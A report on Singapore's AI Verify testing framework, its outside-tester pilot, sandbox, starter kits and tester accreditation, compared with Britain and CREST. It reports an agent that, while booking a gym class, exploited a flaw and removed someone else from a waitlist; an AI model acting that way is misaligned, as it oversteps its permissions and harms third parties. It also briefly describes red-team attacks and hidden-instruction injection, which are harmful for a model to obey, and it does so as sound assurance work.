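# AI Verify: Singapore's state-backed system for testing and assuring AI

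## The 2022 framework: how a company tests its own AI

AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to test their own AI systems and report the results. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency that regulates and promotes the country's telecoms, media and digital industries, launched it in May 2022. IMDA worked with the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the national privacy regulator. Singapore has no general AI law, and using AI Verify is voluntary. The idea was that companies would want to show customers and business partners evidence about their systems, and that a common test would give them a standard way to do so.

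### Testing, certification and accreditation

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system and communicating the result, so that others can judge whether to trust it. The UK government describes the field similarly. It matters whether the company tests its own system (self-assessment) or an outside firm does (third-party testing).

Certification goes further than either. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system "meets specific requirements". Nobody can certify a system, therefore, until someone has written requirements that it can meet or fail. Accreditation is recognition that a testing firm is competent within a stated scope, and it does not certify the AI systems the firm tests.

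AI Verify began as self-assessment, with no certificate at the end.

### From guidance to a test

The 2022 framework built on the Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for private companies that Singapore published in 2019 and revised in 2020. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, traces the guidance to two principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should put human well-being and safety first. The guidance turned these principles into practices for internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. For instance, a company would weigh the probability and severity of harm to decide how closely a person should supervise the system. The 2020 edition came with a self-assessment checklist.

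A company could follow all this advice and still have little evidence to show outsiders beyond its own word. Meanwhile, the European Commission was drafting an AI Act that was likely to apply to companies outside Europe, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists that prospect among the influences on Singapore's next step. In July 2021, PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* set out the design of a test. An MVP, or "minimum viable product", is a first version with just enough features for early users to try. By the launch, ten companies, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, had tried the product or commented on it.

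### Eleven principles and two kinds of check

The framework has eleven principles in five groups. IMDA drew them from principles already common to international documents, such as those of the OECD and the European Union. A company assesses itself against them in two ways. A technical test measures the AI system's behaviour, such as its error rate for different groups of people. A process check establishes whether documents show that the company carried out a required practice, such as a risk assessment.

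| Group | Principle | Assessment in the 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency on the use of AI | Transparency | Process checks |
| Understanding how a model reaches a decision | Explainability | Technical test and process checks |
| | Repeatability and reproducibility | Process checks |
| Safety and resilience | Safety | Process checks |
| | Security | None yet |
| | Robustness | Technical test and process checks |
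| Fairness | Fairness | Technical test and process checks |
| | Data governance | None yet |
| Management and oversight | Accountability | Process checks |
| | Human agency and oversight | Process checks |
| | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | None yet |

*How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* (Yeong, Lee and Tan, 2023), written by three of the officials behind the project, explains that the pilot left out security and data governance because testing regimes for both were already well developed internationally. That reason does not obviously apply to the third gap, well-being, which is a broad social goal with no established testing regime.

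The 2022 version used only documents to check five of the eight principles it assessed. Among these, safety is the most likely to mislead a casual reader. A company satisfied it by producing evidence that it had assessed the risks, dealt with the known ones and judged what remained, but it did not have to measure how often the system did something harmful.

For the technical tests, IMDA mostly packaged open-source libraries that data scientists already used: SHAP for explainability, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for robustness, and AIF360 and Fairlearn for fairness. It added an interface, a checklist and a report format around them.

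### Explainability, from principle to report

PDPC's 2021 design sets out each principle in a fixed order, with a definition, testable criteria, a testing process for each criterion, a metric and, where one exists, a threshold. The threshold is a value of the metric that counts as acceptable.

The framework defines explainability as the ability to assess the factors behind an AI system's decision, its overall behaviour and its implications. The first of the 2022 version's two criteria for explainability was that the developer runs methods that help users understand what drives the model. The process was a technical test that estimates how much each input feature contributes to the model's output, and the metric was the set of values that a tool such as SHAP produces. SHAP, which is based on cooperative game theory, treats the input features as players who jointly produce a prediction. It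 credits each feature with the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to different combinations of the others.

The second criterion was that the developer shows a preference for models that can explain their decisions, or that people can interpret without extra tools. Software cannot measure a preference, so the process was for the company to write down why it chose its model, what risks it saw and what trade-offs it made, and the metric was whether that document existed.

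The results then go into a report. The AI Verify Foundation, the non-profit IMDA subsidiary that now looks after the framework, published a dummy version, *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), for an imaginary company's credit-risk model. Its explainability chart ranks eight features, including loan amount, income, age, gender and race, by the absolute size of their SHAP values. The accompanying advice is that the company should consider disclosing these factors to stakeholders, and may group sensitive ones into broader categories. That part of the report does not address whether a lender should use race at all.

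The process check for explainability reads "No" because the imaginary company never documented its choice of model. According to the report, the company may therefore be unable to tell stakeholders how the model reaches its recommendations. The company decides whether that risk is acceptable.

The front page of results gives "3 / 3" for technical tests successfully run, which means only that the software finished. In the robustness test, the toolkit alters the test data to try to change the model's predictions, then compares accuracy before and after. The imaginary model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. According to the commentary, the drop is large and the model "may not be robust", but the test still counts as one of the three successes. The checklist of 85 process checks also counts as complete, although the company answered 32 with "Yes", 29 with "No" and 24 with "Not Applicable".

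### An invented hiring model

The company's own choices matter most for fairness. Suppose a model screens job applicants from two groups, each with 100 qualified people. It wrongly rejects 10 qualified applicants from group A and 25 from group B. It also wrongly accepts 18 unqualified applicants from group A and 15 from group B.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 | |
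| Qualified but rejected | 10 | 25 | |
| False negative rate (share of the qualified whom the model rejects) | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Unqualified but accepted | 18 | 15 | |
| All accepted | 108 | 90 | |
| False discovery rate (share of the accepted who are unqualified) | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 points |

The model's false negative rate is two and a half times as high for group B, so qualified people in that group are more likely to be rejected. The same model's false discovery rate is equal for both groups (18 of 108 and 15 of 90), and both calculations are correct.

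The company chooses which fairness metrics to feature. The AI Verify Foundation notes in its guide that more than 20 exist and no model can satisfy them all at once, so the toolkit includes a decision tree to help. The company first names the sensitive feature (gender, say), the opportunity at stake and the group that counts as qualified for it. It then states whether fairness in this case means equal representation, correct predictions or avoiding wrong ones; whose outcome it is more concerned about; and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In the guide's own job-application example, the employer cares most about qualified people getting the job, and a person stays involved in the decision. The tree then selects the true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the model accepts. For the invented model, that rate is 90% for one group and 75% for the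 other, the same 15-point gap as in the share of qualified people it rejects.

The toolkit also prompts the company to record its reasons for each choice. This is a modest safeguard, because a reader who disagrees with the metric can at least see the argument for it.

The report gives no pass or fail for the 15-point gap, because the 2022 version contained no thresholds. In 2021 PDPC had conceded that acceptable values "often do not exist", whether from industry or from regulators, because the technology was young and changing quickly. Omitting thresholds is sensible in that a gap that is tolerable in a film recommender may be intolerable in hiring, and a number fixed too early could become a target that companies meet only on paper. But without a threshold, the company that built the model also judges the result. In the sample report, there is no recommendation for further action if the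 company considers the gap "negligible and acceptable".

IMDA meant the lack of agreed metrics and thresholds to be temporary. One aim of the 2022 pilot was to start building an industry consensus on which ones were acceptable, according to *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot*, a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information (2022) said in its launch statement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system "will be free from risks or biases or is completely safe".

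### Why the company holds the test

A company downloads the toolkit and runs it on its own machines, so it doesn't have to share its model or data. This removes an obvious reason to refuse testing, because a model may be a trade secret and the records needed to test it for bias are often personal data. An agency with no legal power to demand either was unlikely to get them by asking.

This arrangement puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank is considering buying the hiring model and receives an AI Verify report from the vendor. The vendor supplied the test data, named the sensitive feature, chose the metric and filled in the checklist. The bank can learn from a "Yes" on the checklist that a document exists, but it has to take the document's quality on trust. It cannot rerun the tests because it has neither the model nor the data. The sample report includes a notice that only unmodified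 output from the toolkit counts as an AI Verify report, which gives some protection against altered charts but none against test data that makes the model look better than it is.

The report would still be of some use to the bank. In it, the vendor commits to specific figures and admits which practices it has not adopted, and the bank can follow up on both. The danger is that the bank might read too much into the report. The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, a study of AI governance tools generally, warns that incomplete or ineffective tools can create "a false sense of confidence".

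*Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an early article from IMDA's side, presented the pilot to an international audience on the OECD's AI policy site. It called self-assessment "a start" and said companies would also need independent testers, advisers for firms without the expertise, and certification bodies to approve test reports. Outside testers joined the effort in a separate pilot in 2025.

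### What changed after 2022

At first only companies that registered for the pilot could get the toolkit. In June 2023 IMDA made the code open source, so anyone could run it, change it or build it into a paid service. By then the checklist also covered the three areas it had lacked, with 14 process checks for security, four for data governance and one for well-being.

ChatGPT had appeared half a year earlier, but the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit "cannot test generative AI". It handled models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. A tester can compare those models' outputs with known right answers, which seldom exist for a chatbot's replies to open questions.

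The Foundation responded in May 2024 by launching Project Moonshot, a separate tool for applications built on large language models. Moonshot tests them in two ways. In benchmark testing, the application answers a set of questions and the tool scores the answers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a true-or-false item that describes nasi lemak, the coconut rice dish, as Indian. In red teaming, people or programs try to provoke the application into bad behaviour. The benchmarks cover invented or inaccurate answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The original toolkit is still used for older kinds of AI, and in April 2025 it incorporated Veritas, a set of tests for financial institutions.

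The AI Verify Foundation extended the framework to generative AI on 29 May 2025, in the latest release listed on its site. The current version applies the same eleven principles to traditional and generative AI, and the online checklist has 106 checks. For generative AI, the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* adds technical safety testing through benchmarks and red teaming, which fills the most serious gap in the 2022 version. Its explainability requirements are weaker for generative AI than for traditional AI. The test of feature contributions applies only to traditional AI, while a company with a language model documents its choice of model and applies whatever explanatory techniques it can. The framework acknowledges that it may not be possible to explain how a black-box model arrived at a particular output.

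The current framework still sets no pass marks for the technical tests of safety, robustness and fairness. The system owner still picks the fairness metric for a traditional model, and for generative AI the owner, product manager or risk team should decide whether the scores are acceptable for the intended use. The 2023 checklist suggested a limit of 1.96 standard deviations on how far repeated runs of a model could differ, but the current one refers instead to the limits that the system owner accepts. IMDA's Starter Kit, its separate voluntary guidance on testing language-model applications, does include advice on how to assess whether thresholds are met.

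Progress has been easier on the other aim of 2022, fitting AI Verify to foreign rules. The AI Verify Foundation lists mappings, or tables of correspondences, to four documents. Two are from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its AI Risk Management Framework and the companion profile for generative AI. The others are the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI from the G7's Hiroshima process, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The ISO/IEC 42001 mapping, in the Foundation's *Resource Library*, matches the standard's controls to AI Verify's process checks, so that a company can use one set of documents for both. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must still go to an outside certification body.

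## The 2025 pilot: outside testers examine real applications

Under AI Verify, each company tested its own system. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which outside firms tested other organisations' generative AI applications. According to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, the launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), the aims included shaping future standards and growing the local and international markets for third-party assurance. Companies signed up in February, tested in March and April, and presented their lessons in May, according to the Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*.

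### Seventeen applications

The pilot paired 17 deployers (organisations that put an AI application into use) with 16 testers. About half of these 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Some deployers and testers paired up by themselves, and the Foundation matched the others. In its main report on the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation lists five ground rules:

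- The application had to use at least one large language model, or a multimodal model, which also handles images, audio or video.
- It had to be live or on its way to release, which ruled out proofs of concept.
- The exercise had to consist of technical tests, not process checks.
- The tests had to cover the application and not only the model underneath it.
- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

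The rule about testing the application matters because companies rarely use a language model on its own. They add instructions, filters and their own documents, and any of these can fail. An airport chatbot with an excellent model can still send a passenger to the wrong terminal if it looks up an outdated page.

Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. Most were used in fairly protected settings. Twelve served staff, and in twelve a person remained involved in the workflow. Fifteen summarised text. Only three used a language model to direct a sequence of actions, as an AI agent does.

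### Choosing the risks, the data and the judge

Each deployer first named the risks that mattered most to it. The deployer and its tester then chose a subset to test in the time available. The most common risk was inaccurate, incomplete or unreliable output, in 15 cases. Breaches of regulations or internal rules came up in nine cases, as did content safety, which concerns harmful or offensive output. Unfair bias came up in five.

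What counted as a failure depended heavily on how the application was used. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities there. MIND Interview, whose product screens job candidates, compared outcomes by sex and race.

Testers drew on four sources of test data, and many combined them.

| Source of test data | Cases | Example |
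|---|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual but innocent use | 10 | Resaro added errors and missing values to 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant |
| Data specific to the application | 9 | Softserve used a hospital's past medical reports |
| Red teaming | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential designs and instructions |
| Public benchmarks | 5 | AIDX ran general content-safety questions on a public health chatbot |

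Public benchmarks came last because no public set of questions covers a company's own documents. So testers had to find or make most of their data, which was the most common obstacle, arising in 13 of the 17 cases. Even a hospital with plenty of old records had to ask its doctors to mark the correct answers in them.

Most testers used another language model as a judge to grade the application's replies, and most also used human reviewers, often to check the judge. (The main report's text gives 14 cases for model judges and 13 for people, but its table reverses the two figures.) A model judge is fast and can handle free text, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the application it is grading. PwC, one of the testers, warned in a guest essay of possible bias when both rely on the same underlying model, though it had not observed this in its own work.

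Familiar metrics can also mislead. "Faithfulness" sometimes means that the source documents support an answer, and sometimes only that they do not contradict it. Under the second definition, an invented answer about something the documents never mention would count as faithful.

Many pairs worked 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few worked hundreds of hours. They spent much of that time deciding what to test and how, so most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

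### Changi General Hospital: right answers from wrong facts

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should return for another examination. The recommendation is supposed to follow American medical guidelines. The hospital eventually wanted to use the application without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic check it could trust. It had been using an off-the-shelf score for summary quality, but such a score may give every claim in a report equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

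The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how Softserve, a digital consulting company, checked the facts and the recommendation separately. Hospital experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised reports. Softserve compared the application's facts and recommendations with the experts'. It also wrote the medical guidelines as rules in ordinary computer code and applied them to the application's own facts to check whether its recommendation followed. The two teams spent around 30 hours on this work.

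The hospital and Softserve kept the scores confidential, but according to the case study, the application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. Checking only the recommendation would have missed these errors. For example, if one large polyp is enough to call for an early repeat examination, the application can miscount the polyps and still choose the right date. The same miscount could produce the wrong date for a patient whose polyps are all small.

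The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the test. Softserve's coded rules omitted some unusual cases. The AI Verify Foundation also reports that extracting the facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting all eight in a single prompt. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the one-at-a-time method because Softserve had used it to prepare the reference data.

### Changi Airport: hostile users and ordinary ones

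AskMax, the chatbot on Changi Airport's website and app, answers the public's questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. PRISM Eval, from Paris, tested it by attacking it, while Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, tested it mostly by imitating ordinary customers.

PRISM Eval's software generated hostile prompts and refined them based on the chatbot's replies. It sent about 27,000 prompts across six categories, including hate, manipulation and illegal activities. A language model scored each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, full compliance with detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack, and the software reported how many steps it needed on average to get one.

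Nobody could say how many steps were enough, because there is no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public-service chatbot, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025). PRISM Eval compared AskMax with the bare language models on its own leaderboard, but a chatbot with filters and a document store is too different for a close comparison. The airport therefore relied on its own expectations of quality. AIDX had a similar problem when it tested Fourtitude's Malaysian chatbot, since an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025). AI Verify had also lacked thresholds in 2022, and bringing in outside testers did not solve that problem.

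Guardrails AI generated about 100 conversations on each topic from the airport's own information. Three automated judges graded the replies:

- The hallucination judge split a reply into separate claims and looked for support for each one in the airport's documents.
- The toxicity judge flagged hateful or otherwise risky language.
- The refusal judge looked for questions that the chatbot declined although it had the information to answer them.

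The check on refusals matters because a chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on the other two checks. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment to make the judges match the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Its reviewers then checked a sample by hand.

The case study gives no failure rates from either tester. The closest thing to a result is a comment in Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) by Joe Chiu, an airport manager, who said the simulation had helped to identify "previously overlooked or under tested cases" and areas that needed improvement. A customer's endorsement on a vendor's website is weak evidence of how well the method works, but it does suggest that the airport learned something it could act on.

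### What a few hundred tests can support

An application that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 test cases in a row. A tester who sees 300 passes and no failures can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day could still fail 100 times a day.

| Tests run, with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
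|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even a perfect score on the hospital's 100 reports would have been compatible with an error in one report out of 33.

These figures apply only if the test cases are independent and representative of real use. Fifty rewordings of one question reveal less than fifty different questions would. PRISM Eval's 27,000 prompts meet neither condition, because the software based prompts on earlier replies and was designed to provoke failures. Such prompts help find weaknesses but cannot show how often an ordinary passenger would encounter one.

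The pilot's main report contains an error about the number of prompts needed to detect rare failures. In a guest essay for the AI Verify Foundation, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, wrote that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts per risk category. At that failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is only about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. The mistaken figure reappears in a footnote to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the guidance that grew out of the pilot. The correct number strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that brute-force testing is impractical for rare failures.

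### Results that the government did not ask to see

IMDA and the Foundation asked how each deployer saw its risks, how the deployer and its tester designed and ran the tests, and what both had learned. They did not ask for access to the test results.

This probably made recruitment much easier. Most of the applications were live, and several belonged to banks or healthcare organisations with regulators of their own. If sharing results had been required, a bank that joined would have had to give a government agency a list of its application's faults. Some testers were also reluctant to reveal much about their methods of attack. Even on these terms, several deployers took part only anonymously.

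The pilot provides almost no evidence about how safe the applications were. The public cannot learn how often any of them failed, or whether the deployers fixed the problems the testers found. Because the deployers volunteered, even a full set of scores would not describe Singapore's AI applications in general.

The lessons on method are more useful, but they rest on practitioners' own accounts of what worked. Without the results, the Foundation could not, for example, compare how many faults simulation and red teaming found. It also published no comparison of two testers' verdicts on the same application. At the airport, the two firms examined largely different risks. Participants asked for testers to be accredited and for standards that would lead two testers to the same outcome on the same system.

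### The Sandbox

On 7 July 2025 IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Despite its name, the Sandbox supplies no software environment for the tests. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) reports that the programme also gives no regulatory approval, and that a test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. Applicants have to add to what IMDA and the Foundation already know, for example with a test of an AI agent or a test in an industry that the pilot did not cover.

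The results stay with the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks to share them. Singapore's regulators may observe, but IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) allows a participant to keep them out. Participants must publish limited details of their methods, including how they decided what counted as a good or bad result. These details could give later testers some of the reference points that the airport lacked.

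IMDA and the Foundation charge nothing for introductions or guidance, but testers may charge deployers. In July 2025 the two bodies were working towards paying part of the deployer's bill, with testing in Singapore as one of the criteria.

By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot, because the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies from 2025 and 13 from 2026, and GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts the 30 applications from February 2025 onward. The Sandbox itself had therefore added about 13 applications in ten months, a slower pace than the pilot's. Three of the 13 deployers (Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude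 and the technology company NCS) had taken part in the pilot, and each returned with a different tester, which modestly suggests that they found outside testing worthwhile.

Some of the newer applications are also more sensitive. The hospital's second entry is a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. MangaChat offers early emotional support to children and young people. Earlybird AI's accounting application uses autonomous agents for part of its work.

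### Two Starter Kits

IMDA turned the pilot's lessons into a Starter Kit for applications built on language models. It circulated a draft in 2025, heard from more than 60 companies and published version 1.0 in January 2026. The draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data leakage and hostile prompts, and the final version added bias in decision-making.

A company using the kit first identifies the relevant risks and sets its thresholds, then runs the tests and assesses whether the results meet the thresholds. IMDA does not offer a universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. Still, setting thresholds before testing is an improvement on AI Verify's 2022 version, because a company that has written down a pass mark in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad score.

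The kit includes guidance that parallels the hospital's experience. IMDA distinguishes output testing, which treats the application as a black box, from component testing, which examines parts such as filters and document retrieval. It considers component tests useful even when the outputs look satisfactory, because a correct answer can come from a system with a faulty component.

IMDA is less demanding about sample size. It suggests, as good practice, at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more attention to unusual cases when the risk is higher. If 50 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, and after 200 it could be about 1.5%. That much testing may be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about shop opening hours, but it would be a poor basis for trusting one on drug doses.

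Agents need further tests because they act as well as answer. On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a second Starter Kit for them, which drew on the Sandbox, the work of Singapore's AI Safety Institute and consultations with more than 20 industry participants. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) gives its four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the test results and the logs of what the agent did.
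4. Keep monitoring the agent, and test it again.

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited an incident that shows why the logs matter. A user in Australia had asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist.

A tester following the kit might start with the risk that a booking agent interferes with other people's bookings, then ask it to book a class that is already full. If the tester looked only at the final output, a confirmed place would count as a success. The tester could see from the log how the agent got it. Chee (2026) explains in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the checks cover the tools an agent used, the information it accessed, the decisions it made along the way, whether it kept within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

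The method depends on detailed logs and a deployer willing to share them. In four of the pilot's 17 cases, testers had trouble because they could not trace closely enough what was happening inside the application.

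## The Foundation and its accredited testers: how this differs from a private market

Most companies that want an outside firm to test their AI have little to base the choice on. The AI Verify Foundation announced an accreditation programme in May 2026 because, it said, nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm and few firms had the skills for technical tests, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). In a private market, buyers would slowly learn which testers to trust through reputation and bad experiences. Singapore chose to accredit testers instead, and the Foundation named the first five on 14 October 2026.

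### IMDA's company, with seven votes

The Foundation is a non-profit company that IMDA wholly owns, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*. It began in June 2023 with seven "premier" members: IMDA, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. Aicadium is the AI arm of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and Red Hat belongs to IBM. More than 50 general members also joined at the start, including Adobe, DBS Bank, Meta and Singapore Airlines, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*. By the end of the 2025 pilot, the Foundation had 200 member organisations.

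Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one voting representative to a governing committee. General members have no vote. The committee advises the Foundation on its strategy, product roadmap and membership, and helps promote the Foundation. A decision at a meeting requires two-thirds of the representatives to be present and a majority of the votes. With the original seven premier members, five had to attend and three votes could pass a motion. Amending the charter takes two-thirds of all the representatives, which also meant five of the seven. If the five American companies had voted together, they could have changed the charter over the objections of IMDA and Aicadium.

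They could not have taken over the Foundation that way. A footnote to the charter states that premier and general members are "not constitutional members" of the company, so they have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives a company's members. IMDA, as the owner, keeps ultimate control. The charter also gives the committee no part in deciding which testing firms to accredit. The companies' influence is therefore advisory, but outsiders cannot easily judge its extent because the committee's meetings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

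The charter does not mention fees. It leaves each member's rights and obligations to a separate agreement with the Foundation, so it does not show what members pay, if anything.

### What the Foundation checks

The programme is open to firms that offer technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. Selling a testing product is not enough. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five criteria:

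- **Technical competence:** the Foundation checks the specific testing services that a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for language-model applications.
- **Good standing:** the firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to business activity in Singapore.
- **Finances:** the firm has to be financially sustainable.
- **Operations:** it needs the staff and systems to take on work.
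- **Business scope:** the services it advertises have to match what it can do.

Applicants pay nothing. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must reapply and meet the programme's standards at that time. That period is sensible because testers had barely begun to examine agents in 2025.

The required commitment to Singapore has little to do with competence. An excellent testing firm in Paris with no plans to do business in Singapore would apparently fail this criterion, so a firm's absence from the list doesn't necessarily mean its work is poor.

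Each accreditation covers a stated scope. IMDA's Ng Cher Pong stressed at the launch that an accredited firm cannot necessarily test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reported. If a firm earned its accreditation by showing that it can test chatbots for invented answers and data leakage, a bank could not tell from that accreditation whether the firm could also test an agent that moves money between accounts. The bank would need to know the firm's scope, but press coverage of the launch gave only the firms' names.

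The Foundation also warns buyers that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that AI systems are completely safe. The assessment does not cover risks that emerge later, differences in how a company deploys the system, problems that arise when it connects to other companies' software, or later changes to the system itself. If a hospital hires an accredited firm to test its chatbot in March and replaces the underlying language model in June, the March results describe a system that the hospital no longer uses. The Foundation leaves it to the organisation that commissions the test to decide which remaining risks to accept.

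The technical criterion also has the same limits as the guidance behind it. A firm could competently test with the Starter Kit's modest sample sizes and still miss a rare but serious fault.

### The first five firms

The five are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All had been testers in the 2025 pilot. Four also did nine of the 13 newer Sandbox tests in the AI Verify Foundation's list from May 2026. AIDX and Knovel did three each, Vulcan two and Resaro one.

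The Foundation had thus followed most of these firms' work for over a year, which is useful experience for an accreditor. But IMDA and the Foundation had not asked to see the pilot's test results, so they had learned more about how the firms designed their tests than about how many faults they found or missed.

Testers had asked for accreditation. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, an account of what participants wanted after the pilot, Miguel Fernandes of the testing firm Resaro argued that formally accrediting vendors and their methods could help ensure a common standard of assessment. He may well be right, though Resaro also stood to gain from being listed as an accredited tester. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, another testing firm, later said at a Foundation event that accreditation would let testers prove their competence, their independence and the consistency of their process.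 The published criteria directly address only competence, and none covers whether a tester is independent of its client.

After the pilot, Yifan Jia, the head of AIDX, asked instead for standards that would make results from different vendors comparable. Accrediting firms does not achieve this by itself. *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'* (정, 2026), a South Korean newspaper's profile of AIDX, reports that the company scores replies from 1 to 5 and gives harmful ones a low score. On PRISM Eval's scale in the pilot, the most harmful replies scored highest, so a buyer could not directly compare the two firms' scores.

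It is unclear how hard accreditation is to get. GovInsider reported in May that the Foundation promised a "meaningful and practical bar". Asenion, Advai and Ernst & Young had also shown early interest, going by the Foundation's list and a report in The Edge Singapore, but none was in the first group. They may have failed, applied late or not applied.

### Britain's larger and less organised market

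By comparison, the United Kingdom's AI assurance market grew up largely without a state programme to accredit testers. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 companies in the market and estimated that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

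Buyers in this market had trouble judging quality. Existing certifications for AI assurance lacked accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body, according to *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Assurance firms struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law, ethics and technical standards, and to get information from their clients. A client might withhold training data or model details to protect trade secrets, or because it did not realise what an assessor needed. Testers in Singapore's pilot had a similar problem when they could not trace what was happening inside some applications.

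The British government considered having UKAS accredit assurance firms by assessing their competence, impartiality and consistency, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute. The main drawback was that few technical standards existed to assess the firms against. Singapore faced the same shortage but went ahead, using IMDA's own guidance instead.

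Britain has instead concentrated on the people who do the work. A government-backed consortium is writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and is exploring professional certification, starting with AI auditors. Singapore went from announcement to accredited firms in five months, but techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that Britain's market still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards in September 2026, a year after the roadmap appeared.

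It is unclear whether the present government has adopted the roadmap as its own policy. GOV.UK now labels it as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", but this does not mean it has been withdrawn. In September 2026 the consortium was still working and an £11 million innovation fund was about to open for applications, so the roadmap is best treated as an inherited programme that was still running then.

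The fund also means that the British market is not purely private. It pays for research, pilot projects and prototypes of new assurance methods, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). Both the British and Singaporean states intervene, and they differ mainly in where they do so.

### CREST, an industry body with its own list

Testers can also organise accreditation themselves. In August 2026 CREST, an international non-profit for the cybersecurity industry, launched an accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI systems. Its members had reported that clients wanted more evidence of their AI testing credentials, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. Singapore's Foundation had identified the same need, but in CREST's case the request came from the market. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reported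 that the new standard was meant to give buyers a recognised way to judge a provider's expertise.

CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools, governance and quality controls, and the evidence it uses to support its conclusions. The tests have to cover the whole system around a model, including the documents it retrieves, its memory and the other software it can control. A tester who examined only the language model might never try hiding an instruction in a document that a company's assistant will later read.

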